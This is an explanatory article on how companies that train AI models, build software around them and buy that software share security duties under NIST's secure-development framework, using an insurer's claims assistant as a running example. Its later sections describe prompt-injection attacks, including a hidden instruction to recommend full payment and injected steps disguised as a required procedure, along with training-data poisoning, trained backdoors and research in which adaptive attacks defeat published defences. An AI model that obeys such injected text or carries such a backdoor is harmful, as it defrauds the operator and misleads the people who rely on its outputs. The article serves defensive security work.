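# How AI model producers, AI system producers and AI system acquirers share responsibility for security practices

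## Who are the three parties, and what do they divide?

Often one company trains an AI model, a second builds software around it, and a third buys the software and gives it to its staff or customers. Each company can do only part of the work of protecting the AI product against theft, tampering and misuse. A shared responsibility model divides that work among them, and a contract can record the division.

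### The three roles

The names of the parties come from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that writes technical standards and guidelines. Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, addressed three kinds of organisation:

- An AI model producer develops its own generative AI or dual-use foundation model.
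- An AI system producer develops software that uses such a model.
- An AI system acquirer acquires a product or service that uses one or more AI systems.

Their guideline, the AI profile for short, takes its technical definitions from a US executive order of October 2023. Generative AI produces synthetic content, such as text or images, by imitating its training data. A dual-use foundation model is a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public safety. One such task is helping a novice make a chemical weapon. A company that trains only a small classifier to score insurance claims for fraud is therefore not an AI model producer in NIST's sense. The definition of an AI system is wider. It covers any software, hardware, application or tool that operates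 wholly or partly by AI, so the buyer of that classifier is still an AI system acquirer.

A model is one component of a system. It computes outputs from inputs, and its weights, the numbers learned in training, help determine those outputs. The rest of the system supplies the login page, the customer database, the record of who asked the model what, and the code that collects documents and passes them to the model. An attacker can target the model, for example by copying its weights, or the system around it, for example by logging in with a clerk's stolen password and reading other people's files through an AI assistant. In the second case, the model may have worked exactly as its producer intended.

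In a hypothetical example of the three roles, an insurer buys a claims assistant from a software company to settle motor claims faster. When a claims handler opens a file, the assistant gathers the claimant's letter, the repair estimate and the policy wording, adds instructions that the software company wrote, and sends it all over the internet to a model company. The model company runs its model on the text and returns a summary and a proposed payment, which the assistant shows to the handler. This is a hosted model, meaning that customers reach it over a network and the weights stay with the host. If the software company had chosen an open-weight model, it could have downloaded the weights and run the model itself. The software company has contracts with both the insurer and the model company, but those two have no contract with each other.

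One organisation can hold two or three of the roles. If the model company sells its own claims assistant, it is both AI model producer and AI system producer. If the insurer's own programmers build the assistant, the insurer is both AI system producer and AI system acquirer. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.1* (Souppaya, Scarfone and Dodson, 2022) is the general software guideline that the AI profile extends. It counts both internal development teams and developers who work inside an acquirer as software producers. A model company that trains a model, sells an assistant and buys a payroll service that uses another firm's model holds all three roles, though for different products.

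A company can fit more than one of these roles. If the software company fine-tunes an open-weight model, meaning that it trains the model further, on old claims, it would be doing some of a model producer's work, whether or not the result counts as its own model, because Booth and colleagues count fine-tuning as part of model development. A hosted model is also an application that operates by AI, so the software company is something of an acquirer when it buys access to one. The division of duties depends less on the label than on who did the training and who runs the machines.

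### Practices and tasks

The parties divide secure development practices. An organisation follows these practices while it designs, builds and maintains software, so that the software has fewer vulnerabilities, the remaining ones do less harm, and the same mistakes do not recur. Souppaya and colleagues count weak configuration settings, incorrect trust assumptions and outdated risk analysis as vulnerabilities, as well as coding errors.

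The Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) is a voluntary catalogue with two main levels, practices and tasks. A practice is a goal, with a name, an identifier and a short explanation of its benefit. A task is an action that an organisation may need to take to reach that goal. For example, practice PW.4 is to reuse existing, well-secured software, and its task PW.4.4 is to verify that acquired components meet the organisation's requirements throughout their life cycles. Most tasks come with references to other standards and optional examples of how to perform them. Version 1.1 of the SSDF, from February 2022, contains 19 practices and 42 tasks in four groups.

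| Group | Aim | Example of a task | The task in the insurer case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare the Organization (PO) | People, processes and technology are ready for secure development | PO.1.3: communicate security requirements to suppliers of commercial software components | The software company puts its security requirements into its contract with the model company |
| Protect the Software (PS) | Outsiders cannot tamper with the software or gain access to it | PS.2.1: give acquirers the information they need to verify the software's integrity | The software company publishes a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file, for a plug-in that the insurer installs |
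| Produce Well-Secured Software (PW) | Releases contain few vulnerabilities | PW.5.1: follow secure coding practices that suit the language and environment | The software company's programmers make the assistant check every uploaded file before opening it |
| Respond to Vulnerabilities (RV) | The producer finds remaining vulnerabilities, deals with them and prevents similar ones | RV.1.3: have a policy on disclosing and remedying vulnerabilities, and the staff to carry it out | The model company gives outside researchers an address for reports and names the team that answers them |

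The SSDF describes outcomes and leaves the choice of tools to each organisation. Souppaya and colleagues expected producers to carry out practices to different degrees, depending on risk, cost and feasibility, and to skip those that do not apply, rather than treat the SSDF as a checklist. The SSDF also leaves each organisation to define terms such as "well-secured" and "qualified person", so two parties can agree that one of them performs a task and still mean different things by it.

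The AI profile keeps the four groups and has 20 practices and 48 tasks. Its one new practice, PW.3, has three tasks and is to confirm the integrity of data before using it to train, test, fine-tune or align a model. The other new tasks are to monitor software in development environments (PO.5.3), protect training data (PS.1.2) and protect weights (PS.1.3). The profile also gives every task a priority of high, medium or low, and adds recommendations or notes about AI to most of them. In the first version of the SSDF, PW.3 covered third-party software. Version 1.1 moved those tasks elsewhere, and the AI profile reuses the number for training data, so a contract that cites PW.3.1 should also name the document.

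In December 2025, Booth, Ogata and colleagues published a public draft of the revised framework, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2*. It kept the four groups and added two practices, PO.6 on continuous improvement and PS.4 on robust and reliable updates. NIST planned to finish the revision by 31 March 2026, but its *Secure Software Development Framework* web page, updated on 13 April 2026, still listed version 1.1 as final.

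### The precedent of cloud computing

Cloud computing made it familiar for a supplier and its customer to divide responsibility for security. The customer rents computing from a provider over a network, and the division depends on how much it rents. NIST (2011) devoted a section of its cloud reference architecture to the scope of control between provider and consumer, and NIST (2013) noted that responsibilities for control, security and configuration shift with the type of service.

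With infrastructure as a service, the customer rents processing power, storage and networks, and installs the software it chooses. InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, reproduces NIST's definition, under which the customer controls the operating systems, storage, applications and perhaps a few network components such as host firewalls. The customer is therefore responsible for keeping the operating system up to date.

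With a rented platform (platform as a service), the provider takes over that job. The customer deploys its own applications, using programming languages and tools the provider supports. *Shared responsibilities for cloud computing* (2015), a Microsoft paper, assigns all physical, host and network duties to the provider from this point on.

With software as a service, such as Microsoft 365, the customer uses a finished application through an account. Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* makes the provider responsible for everything except data, devices, accounts and identities. Microsoft's *Shared responsibility* lists data, endpoints, accounts and access management as the customer's responsibility for every type of service.

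In this scheme, each party is responsible for what it controls. The provider patches the servers because the customer cannot log in to them, and the customer decides which employees can see which files because the provider cannot know who should. The two can also share responsibility for a single safeguard. In the 2015 paper's example, the customer configures multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password, and Microsoft ensures that the feature works. If the customer never turns it on and a thief logs in with a stolen password, Microsoft has still met its responsibility.

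Even with two parties, it is not always easy to tell who is responsible for what. Microsoft's *Patch me if you can* compares the provider and customer to the maker and owner of a car, but says the division is less clear in the cloud because responsibilities vary by type of service. Providers also describe their own responsibilities differently. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, quotes Amazon as taking responsibility for the "hardware, software, networking, and facilities" that run its cloud, and Microsoft as taking responsibility for physical hosts, networks and data centres.

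Souppaya and colleagues applied the cloud pattern to secure development. They expected a provider and its customer to share the SSDF's practices in much the same way, under an agreement. The AI chain complicates this because the software company is both the model company's customer and the insurer's provider. It can safely promise the insurer only what it does itself or what the model company has promised it. The duties differ too, since cloud providers and their customers mostly divide the running of a service, such as who patches a server and who grants access, whereas the SSDF concerns the making of software. The AI profile by Booth and colleagues excludes the deployment and operation of AI systems. The insurer needs both kinds of duty covered, so it needs more than a list of SSDF tasks to establish, for example, who closes the account of a claims handler who leaves.

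### What AI adds

Booth and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems share much of the risk of any other digital system. They identify the blurred boundary between code and data as the particular difficulty with AI.

Ordinary software behaves according to source code that programmers write and reviewers can read, but a model's behaviour depends heavily on its weights, which get their final values only through training and fine-tuning. The usual methods of version control and review work for the code that defines a model's architecture, but less well for the weights, because developers cannot track every step of data collection, processing and training that shaped them. Booth and colleagues warn that some models may be too complex to inspect thoroughly, so malicious code could run undetected. They advise organisations to apply secure practices as far as they can and to document what those practices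 do not cover.

This changes what a supplier can show the insurer. The software company can commission a review of its code and hand over the findings, but the model company cannot read through its weights and report that they are clean, even with full access to them. It can test the model, record how it trained the model and restrict access to the weights. Repair is also harder. A programmer can correct a faulty line of code, but a fault in the weights may require retraining, and Booth and colleagues recommend that organisations allow for the time and expense of rebuilding a model. They also recommend criteria for when to return to an earlier version or stop using the model, which for the insurer means having a way to process claims without the assistant.

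The weights depend on training data, which may come from unknown and untrusted sources. An attacker who plants text on web pages that a model company later collects can try to influence the model without breaking into the company's computers. Security researchers call this data poisoning. Task PW.3.1 is to check the data for signs of poisoning before using it. Task PW.3.2 is to track the data's provenance, the record of where it came from and how it changed, "when known", and to document which data have no known provenance. Booth and colleagues state that verification is not always possible. The cloud scheme assumes that some party controls each component and can answer for it. If the insurer asks for a complete account of the training data, every party in the chain may be unable to give one, and no contract term can create the missing records.

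A model also receives instructions and data in the same text. A conventional program can keep them apart. For example, a well-written database query has separate places for the command and the customer's name, and the database does not execute the name. The claims assistant, however, sends the model a single text containing both the software company's instructions and the claimant's letter. If the letter includes a sentence, in white type on a white page, that tells any AI model to recommend full payment, the model may comply. This is prompt injection, an attack in which someone crafts text to make a model act against its operator's wishes.

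Booth and colleagues recommend that developers log, analyse and validate all inputs and outputs, and clean or discard the suspect ones. That helps, but honest claimants also ask for full payment, so a filter has to distinguish a request to the insurer from an order to the model. The attack also involved the work of all three parties. The insurer accepted the letter from a stranger, the software company's code placed it beside the instructions, and the model company's training affected how readily the model followed the order in it.

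## What does NIST say about dividing the work?

NIST's advice on dividing security work among the three parties takes up one short paragraph of the AI profile. Booth and colleagues write that several organisations may share responsibility for the practices. They consider a shared responsibility model likely when, for example, one organisation produces a model, a second hosts the system that runs it, and others use that system. The AI system acquirer can then make an agreement with the AI system producer, the AI model producer or both. The agreement sets out which party will carry out each practice and task, and how each party will attest that it has kept to the agreement.

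Most of the profile is a table of practices and tasks that does not assign them to parties. NIST offers the agreement as a way to divide these tasks, but leaves the parties to decide who does what.

### The wording of 2022 and 2024

The paragraph closely resembles one in the introduction to SSDF 1.1 about providers of platforms and services and the "tenant" organisation that uses them.

| | SSDF 1.1 (February 2022) | AI profile (July 2024) |
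|---|---|---|
| Parties | A tenant and its platform or service providers | An AI model producer, an AI system producer and an AI system acquirer |
| Why they share the work | The type of service, such as infrastructure, platform or software as a service | Different organisations produce the model, host the system and use it |
| The agreement | The tenant "should establish" one with its providers | The acquirer "can establish" one with either producer or both |
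| What the agreement assigns | Each practice and task | Each practice and task |
| Who attests | Each provider | Each party |

The "should" in the 2022 text makes the agreement a recommendation, while the "can" in the 2024 profile makes it an option. The profile defines a recommendation as something an organisation should do and a consideration as something it should consider doing, and "can" is weaker than both. An insurer that buys a claims assistant without any such agreement goes against the 2022 advice but not the 2024 advice. Neither text binds a private company, so the difference matters mainly in negotiation. An insurer can cite the 2022 sentence as NIST's recommendation, and a reluctant supplier can reply that the text written for AI mentions the agreement only as a possibility.

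The 2022 recommendation still applies to many AI products. Booth and colleagues state that organisations should not use the profile without SSDF 1.1, and the recommendation covers software as a service, such as a claims assistant that the insurer reaches over the internet. On that reading, the insurer should still have an agreement with the software company. The software company should also have one with the model company, because it is the customer of a hosted model.

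The change from "each provider" to "each party" means that the acquirer may also have to attest. Suppose the insurer gives the software company 10,000 old claims for fine-tuning a model. Task PS.1.2 is to protect such data from unauthorised access and modification, which only the insurer can do before the handover. The agreement could make the insurer responsible for the files until then and require it to state that it restricted access to them. Under the 2022 wording, only the software company would have had to attest, and it could not have vouched for what happened to the files before it received them.

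The 2024 passage also lets the acquirer choose whom to make an agreement with. If the insurer makes one only with the software company, the model company owes the insurer nothing under it, and the software company can pass on only what the model company has promised. An agreement with both producers would give the model company obligations to the insurer, but the insurer would have to persuade it to agree without paying it directly. The passage does not mention an agreement between the two producers, although a note in the table allows for one.

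In the 2024 passage's example, the second organisation hosts a system and runs the model inside it, as the software company would do with an open-weight model. With a hosted model, the model company runs the model itself, so it also holds logs and controls access to the running model. Parties that use a hosted model need to adapt the example.

Both versions call for the agreement to specify "which party" is responsible for each task. This wording suits tasks that one organisation can complete alone, but some safeguards, such as multi-factor authentication in the cloud, need two. The parties would then have to split the task into smaller duties before assigning them. Both versions also let the parties decide what form the attestation takes.

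### How the profile's table works

The first two of the table's five columns give the practice and the task. Booth and colleagues kept the wording of SSDF 1.1 except where a tag marks a task or practice as modified or new. The third column gives the task's priority, the fourth adds advice about AI, and the fifth points to related material, including a list of common vulnerabilities in language model applications from OWASP, a software security organisation.

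A high-priority task is critically important to the security of AI model development compared with other tasks. A medium-priority task directly supports that security. A low-priority task benefits secure software development but is generally no more important than most others. Of the 48 tasks, 21 are high priority, 22 medium and 5 low. Booth and colleagues intended these ratings as a starting point for each organisation to set its own. The model company and the insurer may therefore rate the same task differently, so an agreement between them needs to state whose rating applies.

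The fourth column contains three kinds of entry: recommendations (R), considerations (C) and notes (N), which give additional information. The difference between a recommendation and a consideration matters in task PS.1.1, on storing code securely. Recommendation R4 is to permit only indirect access to model weights, so an engineer could, for example, run the model through a program but not copy the file. Consideration C1 is to consider preventing all human access to the weights. A model company could consider C1, decide against it, and still follow R4 by letting two administrators handle the weights through a controlled tool.

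Each entry has its own identifier, such as PS.1.1.R4, which a contract can cite. A clause that cites only PS.1.1 leaves unclear whether the supplier has accepted the AI recommendations or just the general task. For ten tasks the column contains no additions, so readers have to rely on SSDF 1.1. They also need SSDF 1.1 for examples of how to carry out a task, because the profile has none. NIST was considering adding a column of examples in a future version.

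The profile adds six tasks to SSDF 1.1:

| Task | Priority | What the organisation does | Some of the AI-specific advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| PO.5.3 | High | Continuously monitors how software runs and behaves in development environments | Set tools to raise an alert when activity involving a model passes a risk threshold |
| PS.1.2 | High | Protects training, testing, fine-tuning and aligning data from unauthorised access and modification | Consider storing the data securely for later reference |
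| PS.1.3 | High | Protects weights and configuration parameters from unauthorised access and modification | Keep weights apart from training data; add safeguards such as encryption or approval by several people |
| PW.3.1 | High | Analyses data for poisoning, bias, homogeneity and tampering before use | Verify integrity, and provenance when known; consider having a person examine the data |
| PW.3.2 | Medium | Tracks the provenance of data when known and documents which data have none | Track and verify provenance wherever possible, even though some gaps will remain |
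| PW.3.3 | Medium | Includes adversarial samples, inputs crafted to mislead a model, in training and testing data | Test the samples and put limits on their use |

All six concern the development environment, the weights or the data, so they are most relevant to whoever trains or fine-tunes a model. An insurer that only uses the finished assistant has little of this to do itself, but it has reason to ask its suppliers about all six. Stored training data, for instance, help both before and after an incident. Booth and colleagues note under RV.3.1 that reviewing the data afterwards can help to find the root cause of a vulnerability. If the model company deletes the data after training, both it and its customers lose that means of investigation.

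### Tasks that involve another party

The table has no column for the responsible party, but several of its entries require one organisation to deal with another.

Under task PO.1.3, customers communicate their requirements to suppliers of commercial components. The profile recommends that those requirements include the security of AI model development. Souppaya and colleagues suggested putting a core set of requirements into contracts, requiring suppliers to attest that their software complies, and asking for provenance data and a means of checking integrity. They also suggested a process for handling components that fall short, with periodic reviews of any exceptions. The task covers only commercial components, and a software company that downloads open weights free of charge may have no supplier to negotiate with. It then depends more on PW.4.4, under which it verifies the model's integrity,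 provenance and security and tests the model before use.

PO.2.1 is about defining roles throughout development. According to its first note, the roles of AI system producers, AI model producers and other third-party providers "can be documented ...". This allows for a contract between the AI system producer and the AI model producer, which the paragraph on shared responsibility doesn't mention. Because this is a note rather than a recommendation, a producer that documents its own staff's roles but signs no agreements with its suppliers has not gone against it.

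Under task PS.2.1, suppliers help acquirers verify a release. The profile recommends cryptographic hashes or digital signatures for a model, its components and its documentation, and signatures for changes to the model. If the software company downloads weights, it can compute their hash and compare it with the published one. A match shows that the file is the one the producer released, but the company needs separate evidence, under PW.3, that the producer trained the model on clean data.

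Under RV.1.1, the producer gathers information about possible vulnerabilities from acquirers, users and public sources, and investigates credible reports. The profile recommends telling users of AI models how to report problems, and its first note defines those users as the AI system producers and acquirers who use a model. The model company should therefore tell both the software company and the insurer about its reporting channel, even though it has no contract with the insurer. The insurer's staff may be the first to see a fault. A claims handler, for example, may notice that the assistant proposes full payment whenever a letter contains a certain sentence.

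Other entries affect how much one party can reasonably ask of another. Under PS.3.2, producers share provenance data for the components of a release, but disclosing the provenance of training data is only a consideration. If the insurer asks where the training data came from, the model company can refuse without departing from the profile's recommendations, unless it has agreed by contract to answer. By contrast, RV.1.3 includes a recommendation to tell users about a model's inherent limitations and how to report cybersecurity problems.

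Without a column for the responsible party, two organisations can each assume that the other will do a task. RV.1.1 also recommends that organisations log, monitor and analyse all inputs and outputs of AI models. In the claims example, the software company and the model company both handle the claimant's letter and the model's reply. If each leaves the analysis to the other, nobody looks for the hidden instruction. If both keep full logs, two companies hold copies of the claimant's personal details. The profile does not assign these tasks to either company, but leaves each organisation to judge which tasks are relevant from its own perspective as producer or acquirer.

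Booth and colleagues describe a different use of the framework for each role. AI model producers follow the practices to reduce vulnerabilities in their models. AI system producers use the shared vocabulary when they discuss those practices with model producers and when they integrate models into their own software. Acquirers use it to explain their needs to both, for example during a purchase. This suggests an order of work, in which the acquirer states requirements and the producers respond, but it doesn't divide the 48 tasks among the roles.

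### Limits of the profile

Private organisations use the profile voluntarily. Federal purchasing rules have made some practices from the general SSDF commercially important through an attestation form, but the profile does not oblige the insurer or its suppliers to do anything. A contract can oblige them to carry out particular tasks from it.

The contract has to be specific because the profile, like the SSDF, leaves organisations free to adapt or omit entries. If the model company says only that it "follows SP 800-218A", the insurer cannot tell which tasks it performs. One model company might scan every model for backdoors while another decides that the cost outweighs the risk, and both could make that statement in good faith. A list of the tasks performed, the tasks omitted and the reason for each omission would be more useful to the insurer.

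The profile covers sourcing data, designing, training, fine-tuning and evaluating models, and integrating them into other software, so the software company's work on the claims assistant falls within its scope. Code that an AI tool wrote for the assistant is also in scope, because Booth and colleagues assume that organisations check all source code before use, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The profile leaves out deployment and operation, as well as most data management outside model development.

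The profile's scope is hard to keep to in practice. Analysing every input and output to find vulnerabilities requires records from the system in use. RV.2.2 suggests that organisations consider being ready to stop using a model at any time and continue their work by other means. For the insurer, that means keeping enough trained staff to settle claims by hand, an operational decision that no developer can make for it. An agreement that kept strictly to the profile's scope would omit the arrangements that some of the profile's tasks depend on.

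### Present standing

In Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, President Biden directed NIST to write a companion to the SSDF for generative AI and dual-use foundation models. NIST held a workshop in January 2024, took public comments, and released the final profile on 26 July 2024. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

The revocation removed the instruction to write the profile but did not withdraw the profile. Booth and colleagues cite NIST's duties under a 2014 statute on federal information security as the profile's legal basis, and their glossary reproduces the order's main definitions, so the terms remain usable. In January 2025, NIST (2025) still stated on its project page that the profile "supports" the order. The April 2026 version of the page, NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF*, lacks that sentence but still presents the profile as final. NIST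 also reports there that it knows of no third-party SSDF profiles, so it had none to list that might have filled in the missing column.

Executive Order 14306 of June 2025 led to the draft of SSDF 1.2, on which Booth and colleagues took comments until 30 January 2026. The draft's passage on shared responsibility repeats the 2022 wording, under which the tenant "should" establish an agreement and each provider attests. If NIST keeps that text in the final version, the general framework will still recommend an agreement, while the AI profile only allows for one.

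The draft does little to connect the two documents. Booth and colleagues do not list the AI profile among its references. They also repeat a footnote from 2022 saying that future work may give acquirers more practical guidance on using the SSDF in specific cases. Acquirers still did not have that guidance almost four years later.

The draft's new practice PS.4 affects the division of work. NIST describes it as a strategy for reliable updates that preferably lets customers control changes to the software and its configuration. The software company can meet that preference for a plug-in by letting the insurer choose when to install a new version. This is harder with a hosted model, because the model company can replace it on its own servers. The insurer can delay the change only if the model company keeps the old version running and the software company lets the insurer stay on it. An agreement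 could therefore set a notice period long enough for the insurer to test the new model on old claims before the switch.

The profile excludes operation, so organisations have to look to other NIST work for guidance on it. Souppaya and colleagues noted in 2022 that the SSDF's practices do not map onto those of the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing security risk, and that different parties are typically responsible for the two sets of practices. In December 2025 NIST published a preliminary draft of the Cyber AI Profile, which applies the Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence and resisting attacks that use AI. The insurer could use the part on securing AI systems to plan its own duties, such as monitoring the assistant and responding to incidents.

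NIST is also developing control overlays for AI systems. A control is a specific safeguard, such as a limit on who may open a file. An overlay selects controls from NIST's general catalogue and adapts them for a particular use. In an August 2025 concept paper, NIST proposed overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The developers' overlay is separate from those for organisations that use AI, so this design comes closer to dividing duties by role than the profile's table does. An organisation that both fine-tunes a model and uses it may still need more than one overlay.

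NIST's *New Live Guidelines for Secure Software Development, Security, and Operations Practices*, open for comment until 24 April 2026, gives more detailed help with the general SSDF by demonstrating its tasks in working software pipelines with commercially available technology. A software company could use it to choose tools and to see how to carry out a task it has accepted. The software company would still have to agree with the model company and the insurer on which tasks it will do.

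## Which party is able to carry out each practice?

An agreement can assign a task to any party willing to sign, but the party also needs the means to do the work. It needs access to whatever the task concerns, such as training data, weights, source code or logs, and it needs to understand how the product should behave. In the claims example, the software company knows that a payment larger than the repair estimate is suspicious. The model company serves many customers and may not know that its model processes repair estimates.

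### Sorting the tasks

Checking training data for poisoning (PW.3.1) requires access to the data, which an AI model producer usually doesn't share. Customers also can't do this check because it takes place before training, and they only become involved afterwards. Whoever stores the model's weights is responsible for protecting them (PS.1.3). A customer that sees only the model's outputs, such as an insurer, cannot encrypt the weights, monitor them for changes or decide which engineers may handle them.

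Handling inputs and outputs safely (PW.5.1) falls mainly to the party that writes the software around the model. Booth and colleagues recommend encoding inputs and outputs so that unauthorised code cannot run. For example, if a claimant's letter contains a fragment of web code, the model may copy it into the summary. If the assistant then displays the summary without encoding it, the claims handler's browser may run the fragment. The software company has to prevent this because it writes the page that displays the summary. The model company has a similar duty for the service that receives the text, but it cannot control a reply after sending it.

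Testing (PW.8.2) has to happen more than once because each party creates a new combination. The model company can test how the model responds to attacks in general. The software company can test the model with its own instructions and code, and the insurer can test the assistant with its own claims and staff accounts.

Verifying acquired components (PW.4.4) also applies to each party in the chain, though each can usually see less than the one before it. The model company can open a dataset it buys and read samples. The software company can send questions to a hosted model and study the replies, but it cannot open the model. The insurer may see only a web page and some documents, but its experienced handlers can judge better than either producer whether a proposed payment is right.

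### Four forms of delivery

Much of the software company's access depends on how it receives the model. In the table below, "cloud platform" means a company that runs another company's model and sells access to it.

| Work | Hosted model | Model resold through a cloud platform | Downloaded open-weight model | Model fine-tuned by the software company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check training data (PW.3.1) | Model company | Model company | Model company, before release | Model company for the original data, software company for the data it adds |
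| Guard weights (PS.1.3) | Model company | Each company that stores a copy | Software company, for its own copy | Software company |
| Handle inputs and outputs (PW.5.1) | Software company, and model company within its service | Software company, and platform within its service | Software company | Software company |
| Scan weights for backdoors (PW.7.2) | Model company | Model company, and platform if it has the files | Model company and software company | Software company, which can compare the new weights with the original |
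| Verify the acquired model (PW.4.4) | Software company, from replies and documents | Software company, from replies and documents | Software company, from the files as well | Software company, before it fine-tunes |
| Test (PW.8.2) | All three parties | All three parties and the platform | All three parties | All three parties, with the software company retesting after each round of training |
| Decide when the model changes | Model company | Platform, model company or both | Software company | Software company |

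The cloud platform is a fourth party whose settings can affect security. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure, and warns that a security finding about the model company's own service does not automatically apply to the platform's service, even under the same model name. The platform may use different filters, hidden instructions or hardware. A host of an open-weight model may also quantise the weights (store them as less precise numbers) to save money. The software company therefore needs to test the model on the platform it will buy from, even if the model company has published its own results.

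When a software company downloads an open-weight model, it takes on a lot more of the work, but some of that work becomes easier. The company doesn't need to keep the weights secret, since anyone can download them, and Booth and colleagues recommend monitoring confidentiality only for closed models. The company still has to protect the integrity of its copy, which an intruder could alter.

If the software company fine-tunes an open-weight model on the insurer's old claims, the new weights may contain traces of claimants' personal details. Under PS.3.2, Booth and colleagues recommend tracking models trained on sensitive data and deciding whether to restrict them to people who already have access to that data. The software company then has to guard the new weights, even though the original ones are public. The division of practices changes if the software company fine-tunes through the model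 company's own service, because it can choose and check the training data but the model company keeps the weights.

### Prompt injection

Each party has its own defences against prompt injection. The model company can train the model to put the operator's instructions ahead of orders found in documents. The software company can mark the claimant's letter as untrusted, repeat its own instructions after the letter, or run a separate program that looks for injected orders. It can also check the model's reply with ordinary code before anyone acts on it. The insurer can require a handler to approve each payment. Booth and colleagues similarly suggest under PW.1.1 that organisations consider whether a model makes significant security decisions without a person involved.

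Many of these defences failed when researchers attacked them with more effort. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (users' attempts to get round a model's rules). They used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker tries a text, studies the result and revises the text. These attacks broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time. The defences' developers had mostly tested them with fixed lists of attacks and reported attack success rates near zero.

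Two of the 12 defences are techniques that the software company could use. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special symbols, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. On a standard set of tasks for AI agents, fixed attacks succeeded against these defences as little as 1% of the time, but an automated adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. People also beat them in an online competition with over 500 entrants, finding 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching. One successful attack presented the malicious steps as a procedure that the model had to complete before it could do the user's task. Repeating the task offers little protection against this, because the injected steps appear to be part of the task.

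Defences in other layers did no better. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) lists attack success rates above 90% against two filtering products, PromptGuard and Model Armor, and 96% against MetaSecAlign, which trains the model itself to resist injection. It also quotes OpenAI's view that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". A model supplier therefore cannot guarantee complete protection to a software company that asks for it.

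These figures describe determined attackers. Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers had a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing power an attack would need. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. Across several defences on one small model, the best fixed attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time on average and the best adaptive ones 41.8%.

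Attacks are also more likely to succeed when the attacker can try repeatedly. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, attackers of a coding agent succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, an attacker with a hundred attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time, so some of the test scenarios probably resisted even repeated attacks. The model company has little control over how many attempts a fraudulent claimant gets. The software company and the insurer can limit them, for example by capping uploads for each claim and sending repeated suspicious letters to an investigator.

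Ordinary code outside the model can enforce a rule however an attacker words a prompt. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested nine set-ups in which a model's instructions contained three secrets, such as a database access code. An automated attacker sent ten texts per round and built on the ones that worked best. Filtering the inputs failed by round 39, and telling the model never to reveal credentials failed by round 49. Of the single defences that failed, sandwiching lasted longest, until round 277. An output filter that blocked any reply containing text from the hidden instructions leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, whether alone or combined with the other defences.

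That last result is weaker than it looks. The filter blocked replies that contained the secret's exact text, and the scoring program counted only such replies as leaks. A reply that spelled the access code backwards could therefore have passed the filter without being counted. Most of the team also worked for Swept AI, which sells tools for checking such defences. The experiment is still good evidence against relying on the model to keep a secret, because every defence that relied on the model eventually failed.

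A fraudulent recommendation from the claims assistant looks much like an honest one, so the software company can't detect it by searching for a fixed string. The company can still write a rule that rejects any payment above the repair estimate or the policy limit, but it needs the insurer to supply the limits. A false payment below the limit would pass, so the handler's review remains useful, though a handler who approves 200 summaries a day may not read each letter closely.

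### Hidden backdoors

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a particular trigger activates. For example, someone could train a model to recommend full payment whenever a letter contains an odd phrase. Booth and colleagues recommend scanning all AI models for malware, vulnerabilities and backdoors (PW.7.2). Whether a party can do this depends on the kind of tampering and on whether it has the model's files.

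Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes two threats. An attacker can put ordinary malware into a model's files that runs when someone loads the model. Existing malware scanners are the first line of defence against this, and a software company that downloads weights can run them itself. An attacker can also train a backdoor into the weights, where there is no malicious program for a scanner to find.

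A customer of a hosted model can only send inputs and read the replies, so it is unlikely to find such a backdoor unless one of its test inputs happens to contain the trigger. A party with the weights can also use a scanner like Microsoft's, which needs the model files but no advance knowledge of the trigger. The scanner first prompts the model with special markers from its chat format, which can make the model repeat fragments of its training data, sometimes including the examples an attacker used to plant the backdoor. It then picks out suspicious strings and gives a high score to any that the model's attention concentrates on regardless of the rest of the prompt, or that make the model's output unusually predictable. The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of one often activates the backdoor too.

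*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 models poisoned with backdoors that produce a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The largest model had 14 billion parameters. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works less well when a trigger leads to varied outputs, such as different pieces of insecure code. It may also struggle when the trigger is a subject rather than a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) drew 512 samples from a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter, and only one was related to the backdoor. A scanner that relies on leaked training data would therefore have very little relevant data to use.

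A company that has both the original model and a fine-tuned version can look at what changed. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) tried this for a team that receives a fine-tuned model from a supplier. The test used a coding model with a planted backdoor that made it send web requests to the wrong address. A script compared the two sets of weights and listed the words that the training had affected most. A language model then read this list and a description of what the supplier was supposed to change, and looked for changes the description didn't cover.

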